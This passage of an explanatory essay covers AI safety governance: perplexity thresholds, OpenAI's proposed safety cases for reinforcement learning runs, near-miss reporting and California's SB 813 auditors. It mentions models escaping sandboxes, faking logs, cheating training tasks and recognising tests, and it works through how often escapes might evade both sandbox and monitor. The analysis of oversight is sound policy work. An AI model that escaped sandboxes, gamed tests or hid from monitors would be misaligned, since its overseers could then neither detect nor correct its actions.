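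Pachocki acknowledges several weaknesses of perplexity, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists. Developers use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't improve when a model learns to reason step by step, even though this can drastically increase its abilities. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while making its model much more dangerous. OpenAI's published values come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

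The best argument for a general measure is that, unlike a virology test, it might give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge at log-perplexities between 0.68 and 0.7, and says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be. A METR commentator quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers perplexity a much better measure than compute alone, because developers keep getting more out of the same computing power.

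Pachocki set no first limit or date, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. A week later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* added that the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, or how well people can detect what a model is doing. That would be a better stand-in for loss of control, since failing to notice what a model does is a plausible step towards losing control of it. But Reuters reported that Pachocki's proposal didn't specify the safety milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

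### Safety cases

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The developer has to make the argument, and a reviewer can challenge any step. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Safety Cases*, Hilton, Buhl and colleagues make a similar argument for the UK AI Security Institute, but they regard the method and its implementation as open research questions.

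On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. The proposal came two months after the Hugging Face attack.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the main checks in the guidelines. Developers would remove training tasks that reward cheating, measure how often a model recognises a test, and set levels of test awareness that would stop further progress. They would also attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, keep records that an agent can't alter, and monitor its actions live. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the later use of a model inside or outside the company.

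Several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. If nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time, the run would pause automatically (IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*).

Many of these checks produce numbers. Suppose reviewers plant 200 escape attempts in the records and the monitor catches 190, or 95%. If the sandbox blocks 99% of real attempts and the monitor misses 5% of the rest, one attempt in 2,000 succeeds unnoticed. This figure assumes that the two safeguards fail independently, the same assumption people made about the reactor's backup systems before the flood. A model that can find a hole in the sandbox may also be unusually good at hiding from the monitor.

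OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because each new level of ability brings complexity that is hard to foresee. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the company's new processes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before external release.

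A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case was largely based on the assumption that it was safe because it had flown for so long, and that the case missed the hazard that probably destroyed it. An AI company with a release date to meet could make the same mistake.

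The vetoes are a partial answer, although the managers who hold them work for the company. Pachocki has since called for industry norms on attacking safety cases before a model's first use, which would help more if outsiders did it. Mowshowitz doesn't know whether OpenAI's proposals would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be a very large improvement.

A safety case for release needs a definition of unacceptable harm, which a developer could take from SB 53, as OpenAI does in its framework under the act. The September checks on training don't need such a definition, because a sandbox escape counts against the safety case even if nobody is hurt. Engineers can therefore assess an escape without predicting casualties.

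### Near misses

American pilots and air traffic controllers can report mistakes and near collisions confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person reports them promptly. NASA receives far more reports than there are crashes to study, so it can find hazards such as confusing runway signs before they cause deaths.

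An AI version could record escapes from sandboxes, faked logs and misuse that a safeguard stopped at the last moment. Risk modellers badly need a count of how often the early steps towards a disaster happen, and these reports would provide one. OpenAI's September proposal includes guidelines for investigating incidents of misaligned behaviour, and tamper-proof records would make such investigations more reliable.

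Counts would need a denominator, such as the number of agent tasks. If one company reports 20 escapes in ten million tasks and another reports five in 100,000, the second company's rate is 25 times the first's, even though the first reported four times as many escapes. Better monitoring would also raise the number of reports, so a regulator that punished high counts would discourage companies from monitoring.

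Companies may fear that a plaintiff or competitor will use their reports against them. The aviation industry handles this with confidentiality and limited protection from penalties. The same approach could work for AI, but the public would know less about individual companies.

Near misses would probably be a more useful stand-in for harm from loss of control than for harm from weapons. Two aircraft that almost collide have usually gone through most of the same events as two that do. But a person planning a chemical attack may use a model privately for months and then give up, without anyone recording a near miss.

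A near miss by definition harms few people or none, so lawmakers can't use the harm floor to decide which near misses a company must report. Officials could still use it to prioritize those in which one more failure might have harmed more than 50 people.

### Independent verifiers

SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, lets a California agency designate private auditors as "independent verification organizations". The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary and the law the first of its kind in the nation. The statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require any developer to hire one of these auditors.

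The law also does not prescribe a measure of safety. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating verifiers. Each applicant must propose its own benchmarks, metrics and methods, and the agency must consider whether the applicant has enough technical expertise and independence. One verifier might run laboratory trials with novices while another tests a company's monitoring, and a customer could not easily compare their conclusions.

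An earlier draft would have done more to establish common measures. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it would have created a state commission to publish minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an AI policy non-profit, as the source of the January version, which also included the commission. The enacted law includes neither the commission nor the two tiers of standards.

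Common measures could still come from the working groups the agency must convene, which will include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to form a standards body by early 2027, according to Mowshowitz. But if verifiers adopted its standards, the companies would be helping to write their own tests.

A verifier may charge the company it assesses market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Critics can cite the credit rating agencies, which before 2008 had a commercial reason to please the banks that paid them. The agency's procedures for suspending or removing a verifier must cover conflicts of interest, false statements and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. Suspension or removal is a serious penalty, but a lenient assessment can lead to it only if someone notices the leniency. Verifiers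 report on their methods once a year, starting no sooner than 12 months after designation.

A developer's main legal incentive to pay for an audit is modest. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant but not conclusive. Customers and insurers might create a stronger incentive by asking for audits.

SB 813 contains no casualty count or dollar figure. SB 53's harm floor could still matter, because SB 813 defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. But a verifier can register without performing compliance audits, so it could assess models without ever checking whether any of them might injure more than 50 people.
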